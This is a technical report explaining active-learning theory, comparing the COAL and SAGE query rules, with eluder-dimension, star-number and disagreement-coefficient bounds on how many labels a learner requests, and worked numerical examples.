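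The last step avoids questions whose answers would teach the learner almost nothing. If all surviving models predict nearly the same cost, any answer fits them about equally well, so the learner can't eliminate any of them. COAL therefore sometimes leaves an item undecided without asking, because two candidates can both have narrow ranges and either could still be the best. The learner can then pick the wrong one, but the loss is at most 2/√i, which is 0.02 at the ten-thousandth item.

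If cost is 1 minus the score, the three replies have estimated costs of 0.38, 0.45 and 0.80. With the separate errors of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.45, the plausible ranges are 0.36 to 0.40, 0.41 to 0.49 and 0.35 to 1. The second reply drops out because its lowest plausible cost, 0.41, is above the first reply's highest, 0.40. The other two remain. At the 400th item, the limit on the width of a range is 0.05, so the learner requests only the cost of the third reply. At the 10,000th item, the limit is 0.01, so it requests the cost of the first reply as well.

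Krishnamurthy and colleagues give two cases that show why COAL needs both tests. In the first, the learner knows the lowest cost exactly and the runner-up is clearly worse. The remaining candidates are far worse still, but their exact costs are uncertain. A learner that considered only the width of the cost ranges would keep requesting these costs, whereas COAL requests none. In the second, the learner sometimes confuses the best two candidates but no others. A learner that requests either every cost or none would then request all K costs, while COAL would request two, so with 103 candidates it would make about 50 times as many requests as COAL.

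| Rule | When the learner asks | What the person provides | What the learner computes for each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | The top-two gap is at most 2L times the width | The best candidate | The greatest distance between the scorer and any surviving model |
| Disagreement test | Surviving models rank different candidates first | The best candidate, or whether the pick was right | For each rival, the greatest lead over the top candidate in any surviving model |
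| COAL | Several candidates could be best, and at least one of them has a wide range | The cost of each such candidate with a wide range | The lowest and highest plausible cost of each candidate |

With the same surviving models, the disagreement test selects the fewest items of any rule that checks every possible change of leader. COAL can select fewer because it tolerates small losses. But it keeps a separate version space for each candidate, so it cannot take advantage of correlated errors. Any plausible cost for one candidate can occur with any plausible cost for another, so the surviving models disagree whenever the candidates' cost ranges overlap.

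The number of items queried is also a poor measure of total effort. SAGE requests one label per queried item, while COAL may request up to K costs. Which method takes less work depends on whether people spend most of their time reading the item or judging each candidate. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore count both the costs requested and the items with at least one request.

COAL and SAGE also differ in computation. COAL needs 2K searches per item, each over the scores of a single candidate. SAGE needs only one, but that search covers all K scores at once, which is hard outside simple classes. In the published version of their paper, Sekhari and colleagues describe a compromise for convex classes in which each candidate has its own models. The learner finds the largest possible error for each candidate by repeated regression and uses the largest of these as the width. This increases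 the bound on the number of queries by a factor of K.

### How the rules performed

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested COAL in 2017 on three datasets that already had labels, revealing only the costs that the learner requested. One dataset covered the 20 most frequent classes in ImageNet, with about 38,000 images, and another covered the 40 most frequent, with about 71,000. The third was the Reuters news collection mentioned earlier, with 103 topics. In all three, the classes form a tree, and the cost of a wrong answer is its distance in the tree from the right one, so confusing two closely related classes has a lower cost than confusing two unrelated ones.

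The learner used linear scorers and the shortcut described earlier, which has no guarantee. The main baseline was passive learning, in which the same kind of scorer received every cost of every item. Each method made one pass through the data, and the results are medians over 100 random orderings.

With a suitable tolerance, COAL matched the test cost of passive learning with 8 to 32 times fewer requests. It achieved a lower test cost with a sixteenth of the requests on both the Reuters articles and the larger ImageNet set.

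COAL reduced the number of items with at least one request by a factor of only 2 to 16. It still queried most items but requested only a few costs for each. An organisation whose annotators spend most of their time reading the articles would therefore see a smaller saving than the factor of 16.

On the Reuters articles, the saving also started late. COAL requested as many costs as passive learning until it had made about 256,000 requests, equivalent to every cost of the first 2,500 articles. Each article contains only a small share of the vocabulary, and for a linear scorer, a word that hasn't appeared before makes the plausible range as wide as possible. COAL began to skip many requests only after all the words had appeared a few times.

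Two further baselines each changed one part of the query rule. One requested either all the costs of an item or none, as earlier methods for several candidates did. The other used only the width of the ranges and did not drop candidates that could not be best. On the larger ImageNet set, neither did much better than passive learning. On Reuters, the all-or-none rule did slightly better than passive learning, and the range-only rule did almost the same. COAL clearly outperformed both baselines, so most of the saving came from using the two tests together and choosing candidates individually.

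These figures are somewhat optimistic because, for each method and tolerance, Krishnamurthy and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the best test results over the 100 orderings. Someone collecting new labels could not do this, because each trial would need its own labels. Krishnamurthy and colleagues recommend setting their tuning parameter for the tolerance to 0.01, which was not always the best value but worked reasonably well on all three datasets.

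Another test of COAL used a task where each request takes computing time instead of human effort. The program had to label every word in a sentence, for example with its part of speech. To evaluate one label for one word, it completes the rest of the sentence and measures the total error. Checking 45 possible labels for each word in a 24-word sentence takes 1,080 completions. COAL needed about a quarter as many completions as passive learning to recognise names in Wikipedia text with similar accuracy. The saving was smaller on another name-recognition dataset and minimal for parts of speech.

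The evidence for SAGE's own rule comes from a much smaller problem. Sekhari and colleagues extended the rule to sequences of decisions and tested it on Cart Pole, a simulated task in which a program balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. The expert was also a program. Their learner took longer to reach the best performance than DAgger, a standard method that queries the expert at every step, but it made far fewer queries. In tests with one, two, three and five experts, it also outperformed a version of itself that queried at every opportunity and received the same noisy answers. These runs used the penalty described earlier in place of the radius, so the proof that unqueried choices are right does not apply to them.

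## Why the number of queries is bounded

Under the gap rule, the learner queries when the estimated gap is small compared with the width. Sometimes the true gap is small too, and the small-gap count T_ε limits how often that happens. Otherwise the width must be large, and the query adds a label that narrows the width on similar items. If the class of models is simple enough, the learner eventually runs out of items with a large width. Sekhari and colleagues turn this argument into a bound on N_T that holds for any order of items.

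### Sorting the queried rounds

The proof is shortest for two candidates and square loss. As before, h_t(x) is the scorer's probability for candidate B minus its probability for A, h*(x) is the same difference under the true scores, and the true gap is |h*(x)|. The learner queries when |h_t(x)| ≤ w_t(x), and with high probability |h_t(x) − h*(x)| ≤ w_t(x) in every round. The radius β now limits the sum of (h_t − h*)² over the queried rounds. Each squared difference in h is twice the squared distance between the score vectors, which changes only the constants.

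Pick any tolerance ε. Every queried round belongs to one of three groups.

1. The true gap is at most ε. There are at most T_ε such rounds, whether the learner queries them or not.
2. The true gap is above ε and the width is at most ε/3. This group is empty. By the triangle inequality, |h*(x)| ≤ |h*(x) − h_t(x)| + |h_t(x)|. The first term is at most the width by coverage, and the second is at most the width because the learner made a query. The true gap is therefore at most 2ε/3, which contradicts the assumption that it is above ε.
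3. The true gap is above ε and the width is above ε/3. The next part of the proof shows that the number of these rounds is at most of order β·dim/ε², where dim is the eluder dimension of the class.

Adding the groups gives

N_T ≤ T_ε + C·β·dim/ε²

for a constant C. There is nothing special about the 3, and a dividing line at ε/2 would also leave the second group empty.

The matching bound on regret follows from the earlier argument about mistakes on queried items. For two candidates, with distances measured on h, it becomes

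regret ≤ ε·T_ε + β/ε.

The second bound, on regret, does not include the eluder dimension because regret depends on the errors the scorer actually makes, which β limits directly. The number of queries depends on the errors it might be making, and in a rich class a scorer can be accurate long before there are enough labels to prove it. Sekhari and colleagues point out that for such classes the number of queries may be large even though the regret bound is still good.

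With K candidates and a general link, the top-two gap changes by at most 2L times the distance between two score vectors. On a queried round the true gap is therefore at most 4L·w_t(x), and the dividing line moves to ε/(4L). The main theorem on SAGE states that, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to logarithmic factors,

regret ≤ ε·T_ε + L²·R/(λε) + L²·ln(1/δ)/(λ²ε),

N_T ≤ T_ε + L²·R·dim/(λε²) + L²·ln(1/δ)/(λ²ε²).

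In the second line, only R is multiplied by the dimension, but the proof multiplies the whole radius by it, including the part that comes from the confidence level. The proof therefore supports a bound of L²·β·dim/ε². The difference matters because the confidence part makes up two thirds of the radius in the running example.

### Choosing ε afterwards

Both bounds hold for every ε at once, and a different value may be best for each.

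Suppose the true gaps in the running example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that T_ε is 1,000,000·ε. With R = 138, dim = 10 and all constants set to one, the query bound is 234,500 at ε = 0.2 and 238,000 at ε = 0.1. It is lowest near ε = 0.14, at about 210,000. The regret bound is lowest near ε = 0.04, at about 5,050. Someone who had to fix ε in advance would have to compromise between the two bounds and would need to know how the gaps are distributed.

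### How often the width can be large

Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013 to analyse learners that explore. It is the length of the longest sequence of items in which each one can still surprise a model that fits all the earlier ones. Sekhari and colleagues use a version that compares every model with f*. For two candidates, let q(x) be the lead of B over A under a model q. The eluder dimension at scale η, dim(η), is the largest m for which there are items x_1, …, x_m, models q_1, …, q_m in the class and a single level η' ≥ η such that, for every i,

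|q_i(x_i) − h*(x_i)| > η' and Σ_{j<i} (q_i(x_j) − h*(x_j))² ≤ η'².

A class with one feature shows how such a sequence arises. Let the feature x and the weight both lie between −1 and 1, let the true weight be −1, and let the scale η be 0.2. A model whose weight is wrong by 1 is off by only 0.11 on an item with a feature of 0.11, which is within the scale, but it is off by 0.5 on an item with a feature of 0.5. Together, the two conditions require the square of each new feature to exceed the sum of the squares before it. The first square must be above 0.01 because no weight can be wrong by more than 2, and the running sum at least doubles with each item after that. The sequence therefore ends after at most eight items, since the ninth would need a squared feature above 1.28. Halving the scale allows two more items, so the dimension grows with the logarithm of 1/η.

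The bound on the third group comes from the lemma that at most about 20·β·dim(ζ/2)/ζ² queried rounds can have a width above ζ. The proof has four steps.

If the width is above ζ, some surviving model is more than ζ away from the scorer on x_t, so either the scorer or that model is at least ζ/2 away from h*. The scorer can be that far off in at most 4β/ζ² queried rounds, because its squared errors add up to at most β. We still have to count the rounds where the surviving model is that far from h*.

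Over earlier rounds, the surviving model and h* are each within β of the scorer's predictions in summed squared distance. Since (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², the summed squared distance between the two is at most 4β.

An item depends on a group of earlier items if every model that is off by ζ/2 on the item has a summed squared error of at least ζ²/4 on the group. If x_t depends on M disjoint groups, the surviving model has a summed squared error of at least M·ζ²/4. That sum is at most 4β, so M is at most 16β/ζ².

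Suppose we sort the items from the remaining rounds into N groups as they arrive, putting each in a group it does not depend on whenever such a group exists. No item then depends on the earlier items in its group, so each group holds at most dim(ζ/2) items. If more than N·dim(ζ/2) items arrive, at least one must depend on all N groups, so N is at most 16β/ζ². The number of these rounds is therefore at most (16β/ζ² + 1)·dim(ζ/2).

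Adding the two counts gives the factor of about 20. With ζ = ε/(4L), the third group has at most about 320·L²·β·dim/ε² rounds, where dim is the dimension at scale ε/(8L). Sekhari and colleagues give 640 and a scale of ε/(4L) in their last line, which does not quite match their lemma.

Two papers adapt this technique to other problems. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) generalises the lemma by using one function to measure a model's fit to the earlier items and another to measure its error on the new one. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) controls the squared widths themselves through a squared eluder coefficient, which is closely related to the ordinary eluder dimension.

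### Linear models

For linear models, a determinant limits the number of surprises. The argument here follows *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014). Suppose that items and weight vectors have length at most 1, and let v be the difference between the weights of a model q_i and the true weights, so v has length at most 2. Define V as (η²/4)·I plus the sum of x_j x_jᵀ over the earlier items in the sequence. If the model fits those items,

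vᵀVv ≤ η² + (η²/4)·4 = 2η².

The new item is a surprise, so (v·x_i)² > η². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (v·x_i)² ≤ vᵀVv · x_iᵀV⁻¹x_i, so x_iᵀV⁻¹x_i is above 1/2. Adding an item to V multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + x_iᵀV⁻¹x_i, so every surprise multiplies it by more than 3/2.

The determinant cannot keep growing at that rate. Each item adds at most 1 to the sum of the d eigenvalues of V, and for a given sum their product is largest when they are all equal. After m surprises,

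(3/2)^m ≤ (1 + 4m/(dη²))^d.

The left-hand side is exponential in m and the right-hand side is only polynomial, so m is at most of order d·log(1/η). For 10 features and η = 0.025 (ε/8 in the running example), the inequality fails once m exceeds 300.

*Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) gives a lower bound of the same order, so the logarithm can't be removed. The running example uses 10 for the dimension, which leaves out both the logarithm and the constant.

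### Other classes

For a finite class, the eluder dimension is at most the number of models minus one. Each surprise requires a different model, because a model that was far off on one item does not fit that item and so cannot produce a later surprise. The dimension is also at most the number of distinct items, since an item cannot be a surprise twice.

A finite class can have a dimension much smaller than its size. Li and colleagues consider parity functions, which depend on whether the number of ones among certain bits is even or odd. With 10 bits there are 1,024 such functions, but the dimension is at most 10, because each new item must be linearly independent of the earlier ones modulo 2 and at most 10 items can be linearly independent. Writing parities over d bits as a generalized linear model with an increasing link would take at least about 2^(d/2) features, so the bound can be small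 even for a class that is not close to linear.

Generalized linear models apply an increasing function, such as the sigmoid, to a linear score. The known upper bound on their dimension is of order d·r²·log(1/η), where r is the function's steepest slope divided by its shallowest. The sigmoid flattens out as probabilities approach 0 or 1, so r² can be very large. Li and colleagues say it is an open question whether the square is necessary. The r² factor arises when the models in the class output probabilities directly. If the scores are linear and the link is applied outside the scorer, as SAGE allows, the class has the same dimension as a linear class, and the flatness affects the query bound through λ instead.

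Even for a single neuron, the eluder dimension can grow exponentially with the number of features. A ReLU neuron outputs θ·x + b when that number is positive and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues prove that the dimension is at least (1/(4η))^(d/2) when the weight vector, including b, has length at most 1. In their construction, the true function is 0 everywhere, and each alternative neuron responds only to items very close to one particular direction. A learner can't tell from labels on all the other items whether the true function responds in that direction, and the number of well-separated directions grows exponentially with the number of features. But because the true function is 0 everywhere, every item is a tie, so all the rounds in the construction already count towards T_ε. The construction shows that the bound is useless for this class, but it doesn't show that the queries are necessary.

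The table gives values for 10 features or bits at η = 0.025. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) collects the formulas used for the linear, logistic and quadratic models. For these models, items and weights have length at most 1, except in the second logistic row, where the weights must be longer to reach 99%.

| Class of models | Eluder dimension |
|---|---|
| Parity functions | at most 10 |
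| Linear | at most 469 |
| Logistic, probabilities between 27% and 73% | at most 582 |
| Any finite class of 1,001 models | at most 1,000 |
| Quadratic | at most 10,500 |
| Logistic, probabilities between 1% and 99% | at most 502,000 |
| One ReLU neuron | at least 100,000 |

For logistic models, some of this growth is unavoidable. In *Eluder dimension*, Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) prove that a closely related dimension can grow exponentially with the largest allowed length of the weights. Their lower bound has a factor of 1/4,300 in the exponent, so it exceeds the number of features only when both that number and the length are above about 50,000. To avoid this growth, they count surprises only among models that are already close to the best one. This local dimension is of order d times a logarithm, and the regret from getting close becomes a separate term in the regret bound.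 They prove this for bandits and reinforcement learning, in which a learner picks actions and observes the resulting losses, but do not treat selective sampling.

### The bound in the running example

With all constants set to one, the second term of the query bound is R·dim/ε² = 138 × 10/0.04, or about 34,500 of the million items. Replacing R with the published radius of 1,630 raises it to about 408,000. Including the factor of 320 from the proof then raises it to 130 million, and changing the dimension from 10 to 300 raises it to 3.9 billion. A learner can't query more than the million items, so at this length the proven bound places no further limit on the number of queries.

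For linear scorers, the determinant argument also applies directly to the widths, without the general lemma. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses this shortcut, called the elliptic potential lemma. With the closed-form width and the published radius, it limits the third group to about 105 million rounds for a stream of a million items, which is far more than the stream contains. For a billion items, the limit is about 131 million, or 13% of the stream, because the radius grows only logarithmically with T.

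A loose constant in the lemma affects only what can be proved, but a loose radius makes the learner request more labels, because the learner uses the radius to compute the width. Suppose the stream contains 100,000 items of each of ten types, and the types have no features in common. After n labels on one type, the width is about √(β/n). If the learner's estimate of the gap g is accurate, it stops querying that type after about 4β/g² labels.

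| Gap of every item | Queries with a radius of 138 | Queries with a radius of 1,630 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22,000 | 261,000 |
| just above 0.2 | 138,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the last case the learner would need 163,000 labels per type to stop, but only 100,000 items of each type arrive. The table also shows that 34,500 is not a forecast, because even with a radius of 138, the rule makes four times as many queries when the gaps are just above 0.2.

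The bound is therefore of little use for setting a labelling budget, especially since T_ε is unknown, but it is more useful for comparing problems. Apart from T_ε, the number of queries grows only logarithmically with the length of the stream, so a stream a thousand times longer needs labels for a much smaller share of its examples. Halving ε quadruples the second term. Doubling the number of features of a linear scorer does too, because R and the dimension both double. The resulting order of d²/ε² matches that of the earlier linear method of Dekel and colleagues, and the general theorem extends that result to any class with a regression oracle and a finite eluder dimension.

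### How many queries no rule can avoid

A lower bound shows how much of this count is due to the problem itself and how much to the rule or the proof. Sekhari and colleagues base theirs on the star number. It differs from the eluder dimension only in that each model has to fit all the other items, not just those earlier in the sequence, so the order makes no difference.

They use a version in which the gaps are clear. For a gap ζ and a small tolerance b, the star number is the largest m for which there are a true function h* and items x_1, …, x_m, all with gaps above ζ, such that for every i some model q_i in the class has these properties:

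- its summed squared distance from h* on the other m − 1 items is below b²;
- it favours the other candidate on x_i, by more than ζ/2;
- its distance from h* on x_i is at most 2ζ.

Each alternative thus reverses the answer on one item and leaves the rest almost unchanged. A learner can rule out q_i only with labels on x_i, so it has to check the m items separately. Each check takes on the order of 1/ζ² labels, so the total is of order m/ζ².

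The proof draws the items uniformly from x_1, …, x_m and makes the true function either h* or an alternative chosen at random. A learner with low regret in all these cases must choose correctly on nearly every item, so its choices identify the alternative. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, gives the minimum amount of information that this takes. Unqueried rounds supply none. A label on x_i supplies at most 32ζ² towards distinguishing h* from q_i, and a label on any other item at most 8b². If b² is at most ζ²/m, these limits lead to

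expected N_T ≥ ln 2 · m/(40ζ²).

The result applies to learners whose expected regret is at most a constant times ζT/m. Sekhari and colleagues print the constant as 64, but the last step of the proof works only with 1/64. On the uniform streams in the proof, a learner that never queries and always follows h* loses at most ζT/m, so a limit of 64ζT/m would not exclude it.

The earlier result about √T queries is an application of this bound. Suppose T = 1,000,000 and a class has 1,000 items, each occurring about 1,000 times. In one model, candidate A is the better choice on every item. For each item, another model reverses the answer on that item only. A learner that makes fewer than 1,000 queries leaves at least one item unlabelled. If that item is the reversed one and the gap is 0.25, picking A all 1,000 times loses 250. The published result, a regret of at least √T, omits constant factors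 such as this 0.25.

A linear class with 10 features has a star number of at least 10 at ζ = 0.2, because reversing the weight of one feature changes the answer only on items with that feature. The lower bound is then about 4 queries with the published constants. With constants set to one, it is about 250, and the second term of the upper bound is 34,500. The upper bound contains R, which is absent from the lower bound, and these figures would differ by a factor of 138 even if the star number and the eluder dimension were both 10. Sekhari and colleagues nevertheless suggest that their upper bound can be improved only by closing the gap between those two dimensions.

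### When the star number is smaller

The star number is never larger than the eluder dimension, and for many common classes the two are of the same order. They are very different for the cut-off problem from the start of the report. Suppose 1,000 items are ordered from lowest to highest, and the right label is "no" below an unknown cut-off and "yes" from there on. The star number is 2, because only the nearest item on either side of the cut-off can change its label without any other label changing. The eluder dimension is 1,000, because if the items arrive in order and every label so far has been "no", the next item could still be the first "yes".

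Li and colleagues show that sequences like this one are the only other source of a large eluder dimension in classes with yes-or-no answers. They define the threshold dimension as the length of the longest such sequence in a class, and prove that the eluder dimension is at most 4 to the power of the larger of the star number and the threshold dimension. The eluder dimension is therefore finite exactly when both are. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relates a version of the eluder dimension for decision policies to the same two quantities. The equivalence does not hold for numerical scores. Li and colleagues give a class with a star number of 2 and a threshold dimension of 1, under the natural definition for scores, whose eluder dimension can be arbitrarily large.

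The cut-off problem also shows that a problem with a large eluder dimension does not always require many queries. Suppose that people always answer correctly. A learner that queries whenever the surviving cut-offs disagree asks about every item up to the first "yes", which could be all 1,000. A learner that instead asks about every 32nd item and answers "no" in between makes at most 31 queries. When it gets a "yes", it has made at most 31 mistakes, and it knows the answer for all later items. It accepts a few more mistakes to make far fewer queries, which a learner using the gap rule never does.

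The order of arrival matters just as much. If the same 1,000 items came in random order, the learner that queries on disagreement would query only about 14 of them, because most new items would fall outside the range still in doubt. For randomly ordered streams, the disagreement coefficient can replace the eluder dimension in the bound.

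## How random arrival and clear gaps reduce the count

In the cut-off problem, a learner that queries on disagreement asks about a new item only if it lies between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" so far. When items arrive in random order, the k-th item is equally likely to take any rank among the first k, and only the two ranks on either side of the cut-off fall inside that range. The probability of a query in round k is therefore about 2/k, and adding these probabilities over 1,000 rounds gives about 14 expected queries.

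Similar reasoning works for other classes when the items are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The items seen so far are then a fair sample of those to come, so a model that is close to f* on past items is probably close to f* on most future ones. If an adversary chose the items instead, it could keep presenting the few on which the model is not close to f*.

### The disagreement coefficient

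Define the distance between two classifiers as the probability that they label a random item differently. Take all the classifiers within distance r of f*, and let D(r) be the probability that a random item falls in the disputed region, where at least two of them disagree. The disagreement coefficient is the largest ratio of the two:

θ = max D(r)/r, over all r above some small r_0.

Hanneke introduced the coefficient to active learning in 2007. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (2021) traces essentially the same quantity to Alexander's 1987 work on empirical processes.

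For the cut-off problem, θ is 2. If a cut-off is within distance r of the true one, at most a share r of the items lies between them. Such cut-offs can fall on either side of the true one, so the disputed region has probability at most 2r.

The coefficient is larger when one label is rare. Suppose the correct label is "yes" inside an unknown interval that contains 1% of the items. If r is below 1%, every classifier within distance r has an interval that overlaps the true one, and D(r) is at most 4r because each end can move in two directions. If r is slightly above 1%, a classifier with a tiny interval anywhere on the line is also within distance r, so every item is in dispute and D(r)/r is about 100. The learner has to query nearly every item until it finds its first "yes", which takes about 100 items on average.

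Random arrival doesn't help when there are 1,000 items and each alternative model reverses f*'s answer on one of them. If the items are equally likely, every alternative is within distance 1/1,000 of f*, and every item has an alternative that reverses its answer, so θ is 1,000.

### From the coefficient to a number of queries

For a learner that queries on disagreement, the probability of a query equals the probability of the region that its surviving classifiers dispute.

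*When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) cites the standard result that, for linear classifiers with d features and error-free labels, on the order of d·ln(1/e)/e random labelled items are enough to bring every surviving classifier's error rate to at most e. After t items, the surviving classifiers are therefore within about d·ln t/t of f*, and the learner queries the next item with probability at most θ·d·ln t/t. Over T rounds, this adds up to about θ·d·ln²T/2 queries. With d = 10 and θ = 10, that is about 9,500 queries in a million rounds, ignoring constants.

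Gelbhart and El-Yaniv prove a converse for learners that skip a query only when they can be sure of matching the best classifier. If an item lies in the region disputed at distance 1/m, some classifier within that distance of f* labels it differently from f*. With probability at least (1 − 1/m)^m, which is a quarter or more, a sample of m random items contains none on which the two classifiers differ. The labels then fit both equally well, so the learner has to query. Apart from a small allowance for failure, the probability of a query after m items is therefore at least a quarter of D(1/m), so such a learner makes many queries when the coefficient is large.

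### Measuring disagreement in scores

For linear classifiers, this coefficient depends heavily on the distribution. Suppose 1,000 equally likely items lie around a circle and the right label for all of them is "no". A straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so θ is again 1,000. But a linear scorer that strongly favours "yes" on one item must also raise its neighbours' scores, which a coefficient based only on labels does not reflect.

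Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, replace disagreement about labels with differences in scores. Let the distance between a model and f* now be the root mean square difference between their scores on a random item. Then

θ = max (ζ²/ρ²) · P(some model within distance ρ of f* is off by more than ζ on x),

where the maximum is over all ζ and ρ above chosen minimum values. For linear scorers with d features, this θ is at most d, whatever the distribution. The proof is short. Let Σ be the average of x xᵀ over the distribution and v the difference between a model's weights and the true ones. The squared distance is vᵀΣv. If it is at most ρ², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

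(v·x)² ≤ ρ² · xᵀΣ⁻¹x.

A model can therefore be off by more than ζ only on items where xᵀΣ⁻¹x exceeds ζ²/ρ². The average of xᵀΣ⁻¹x is d, so by Markov's inequality such items have probability at most d·ρ²/ζ². Multiplying this bound by ζ²/ρ² gives d, so θ is at most d. The items on the circle have three features (two coordinates and a constant), so their θ falls from 1,000 to at most 3.

The two definitions agree in the cut-off problem. Suppose people favour the right label by the same gap g on every item. Two cut-offs with a share r of the items between them then differ by 2g on that share, so their distance is 2g·√r, and the coefficient is again 2.

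### Updating the query rule in epochs

In the original SAGE, the query rule depends on all earlier items and labels, so it changes from round to round. This means the queried rounds are not independent draws, and a coefficient defined through probabilities doesn't apply to them directly. Sekhari and colleagues therefore give a variant for random items that works in epochs starting at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The version space stays fixed within each epoch, so the query rule does too, and every item in the epoch has the same probability of being queried.

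The learner finds the surviving model with the smallest top-two gap on the item and queries if this gap is at most 2L times the width, which is now the largest distance between any two surviving models. The test cannot use the gap under the current scorer because the scorer changes after every label. If the learner does not query, it picks the top candidate of the model with the smallest gap, which is also the top candidate under f*. If it does query, it picks the current scorer's top candidate as before, so the order of the regret bound stays the same.

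The query bound again separates the near-ties from the rounds with a large width. For the second group, the proof runs as follows.

1. At the start of an epoch, every surviving model has an expected squared distance from f* of about β at most, summed over the earlier queried rounds.
2. Each version space contains the next one. Over time, the smallest gap on an item can therefore only grow and the width can only shrink. Any item that the learner would query now, it would also have queried in every earlier epoch, so the earlier queries are a fair sample of the whole region that it still queries.
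3. If the epoch starts at round t, the mean squared distance on that region is at most about β/t. By the definition of θ, a new item then leads to a query with a width above ζ with probability at most about 4θβ/(ζ²t).
4. The epoch has t rounds, so it contributes about 4θβ/ζ² such queries, and a run of a million rounds has 20 epochs.

With the same choice of ζ as before, the result, up to logarithmic factors, is

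N_T ≤ T_ε + L²·R·θ/(λε²).

The coefficient replaces the eluder dimension. It is never more than four times as large and can be far smaller, as in the cut-off problem, where it is 2 instead of 1,000. For linear scorers with 10 features, random arrival removes a logarithm. In the running example, the second term is about 34,500 with θ = 10, compared with 1.6 million if the eluder dimension is as high as its proven limit of 469.

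Sekhari and colleagues define θ as the maximum over all distributions, because the queried items follow their own distribution, which depends on the run. A favourable distribution of items therefore does not lower θ in their theorem. The first step of the proof relies on a lemma whose constant they show only to be below 100,000, so the published constants are again too loose for setting a budget.

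### Rates when near-ties are rare

If items arrive at random, the small-gap count T_ε is close to T times the probability that an item's gap is at most ε. The Tsybakov condition limits this probability to at most c·ε^α, where c is a constant and α is the noise exponent. If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, c and α are both 1. A larger α means near-ties are rarer. With α = 0, the condition allows a fixed share of items to be exact ties.

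With square loss and c = 1, the bound on N_T is T·ε^α + R·θ/ε². The first term grows with ε and the second shrinks, so up to a constant the best choice is the ε at which they are equal:

T·ε^α = R·θ/ε², which gives ε = (Rθ/T)^(1/(α+2)).

Putting this value back into either term gives

N_T of order (Rθ)^(α/(α+2)) · T^(2/(α+2)).

The table holds Rθ at 1,000 and leaves out constants and logarithms.

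| Noise exponent α | ε at the balance, for a million items | Queries in a million items | Queries in a billion items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 31,600 | 1,000,000 |
| No limit | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At α = 1, the learner queries a tenth of the items in a stream of a million, but only a hundredth in a stream of a billion. At α = 0, the fraction queried does not fall as the stream grows, because near-ties can make up a constant fraction of the items.

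The regret has the order R^((α+1)/(α+2)) · T^(1/(α+2)), which does not depend on θ. With R = 100 and a million rounds, it falls from 10,000 at α = 0 to 1,000 at α = 2. The algorithm achieves either rate without knowing α or c, which is useful because, as Sekhari and colleagues point out, there is in general no way to estimate them.

The last row of the table is the limiting case, and its figure of 1,000 applies only if people never disagree. As α grows with c fixed at 1, ε^α goes to zero for every ε below 1, so every gap has to be 1. If every true gap instead exceeds a hard margin g_0, the condition uses (ε/g_0)^α, and the balance moves to ε = g_0. The number of queries is then of order Rθ/g_0², or 25,000 when g_0 = 0.2.

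Under a hard margin, the number of queries grows logarithmically with T if θ stays bounded and R grows at most logarithmically. Linear scorers meet both conditions. In the running example with g_0 = 0.2, the count rises from 34,500 for a million items to 51,800 for a billion. Without a hard margin, the count grows faster, even if near-ties are very rare. At α = 10, the learner needs about three times as many queries for a stream a thousand times longer.

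A hard margin does not guarantee a small label count if θ is large, as in the class of 1,000 reversible items. Foster and colleagues describe the same problem in contextual bandits, where the learner sees only the reward of the action it picks. For some classes of |F| models with a gap of g_0, every algorithm has regret of order |F|/g_0. With a million models and a gap of 0.2, |F|/g_0 is 5 million. If regret grew only with the logarithm of the number of models, the corresponding figure would be about 69 per action.

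### The guarantees for COAL

Krishnamurthy and colleagues judge COAL, which requests the costs of individual candidates, by the expected excess cost of the final scorer, not by regret during the run. They define two disagreement coefficients that match its two tests, both based on the set of models whose expected cost is within r of the lowest. The first, θ_1, uses the probability that, for at least one candidate, these models disagree about whether it is the best and differ by more than ψ in its predicted cost. It is the largest value of this probability times ψ/r over all r and ψ. The second, θ_2, instead uses the sum of the corresponding probabilities for all K candidates, so it is at most K·θ_1.

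With no assumption about noise, COAL requests at least one cost on up to about T·θ_1·√(Kν) items, where ν is 324 times a term of order d·ln T. This bound is proportional to T and is below T only if θ_1 is very small. With two candidates, d = 10, a million items and δ = 0.05, ν is about 56,700, so θ_1 would have to be below 0.003, even if the theorem's unstated constant is 1. Krishnamurthy and colleagues compare this to classification with two labels, where learners without a noise assumption can reduce the number of labels they request by at most a constant factor.

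Under a hard margin, the number of items on which COAL requests costs is at most of order K·ν·θ_1·ln T/g_0², which grows only as the square of ln T. The excess cost is of order K·ν/(g_0·T). To halve its excess cost, a passive learner needs about twice as many labelled items. COAL also has to see about twice as many items, but it requests costs on only a few more. When the stream grows from a million items to a billion, a passive learner's labels increase a thousandfold, while COAL's bound roughly doubles. This is the exponential saving that Krishnamurthy and colleagues claim. Under the Tsybakov condition, their bound grows as T^(2/(α+2)), the same power as for SAGE, and lower bounds for two labels show that no algorithm can improve on this power.

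COAL's logarithmic rate depends on never readmitting eliminated models. An earlier version could readmit them, and its bound under a hard margin grew as a power of T. The epoch version of SAGE needs nested version spaces for the same reason.

The bound on the total number of costs does not show the full benefit of choosing candidates individually. If only two of 103 candidates are ever confused, θ_2 is far below 103·θ_1. The bound without a noise assumption contains only θ_2, but the hard-margin bound also contains K·θ_1. Krishnamurthy and colleagues could remove that term by setting the limit on the width of a cost range according to g_0, but g_0 is unknown and they prefer a limit that does not depend on it.

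### What changes without realizability

All these rates for SAGE and COAL assume that f* belongs to the class. Agnostic learning, which measures the learner only against the best classifier in the class, does not require this assumption. *Activized Learning* (2011) describes A², by Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, as the first real progress on agnostic active learning.

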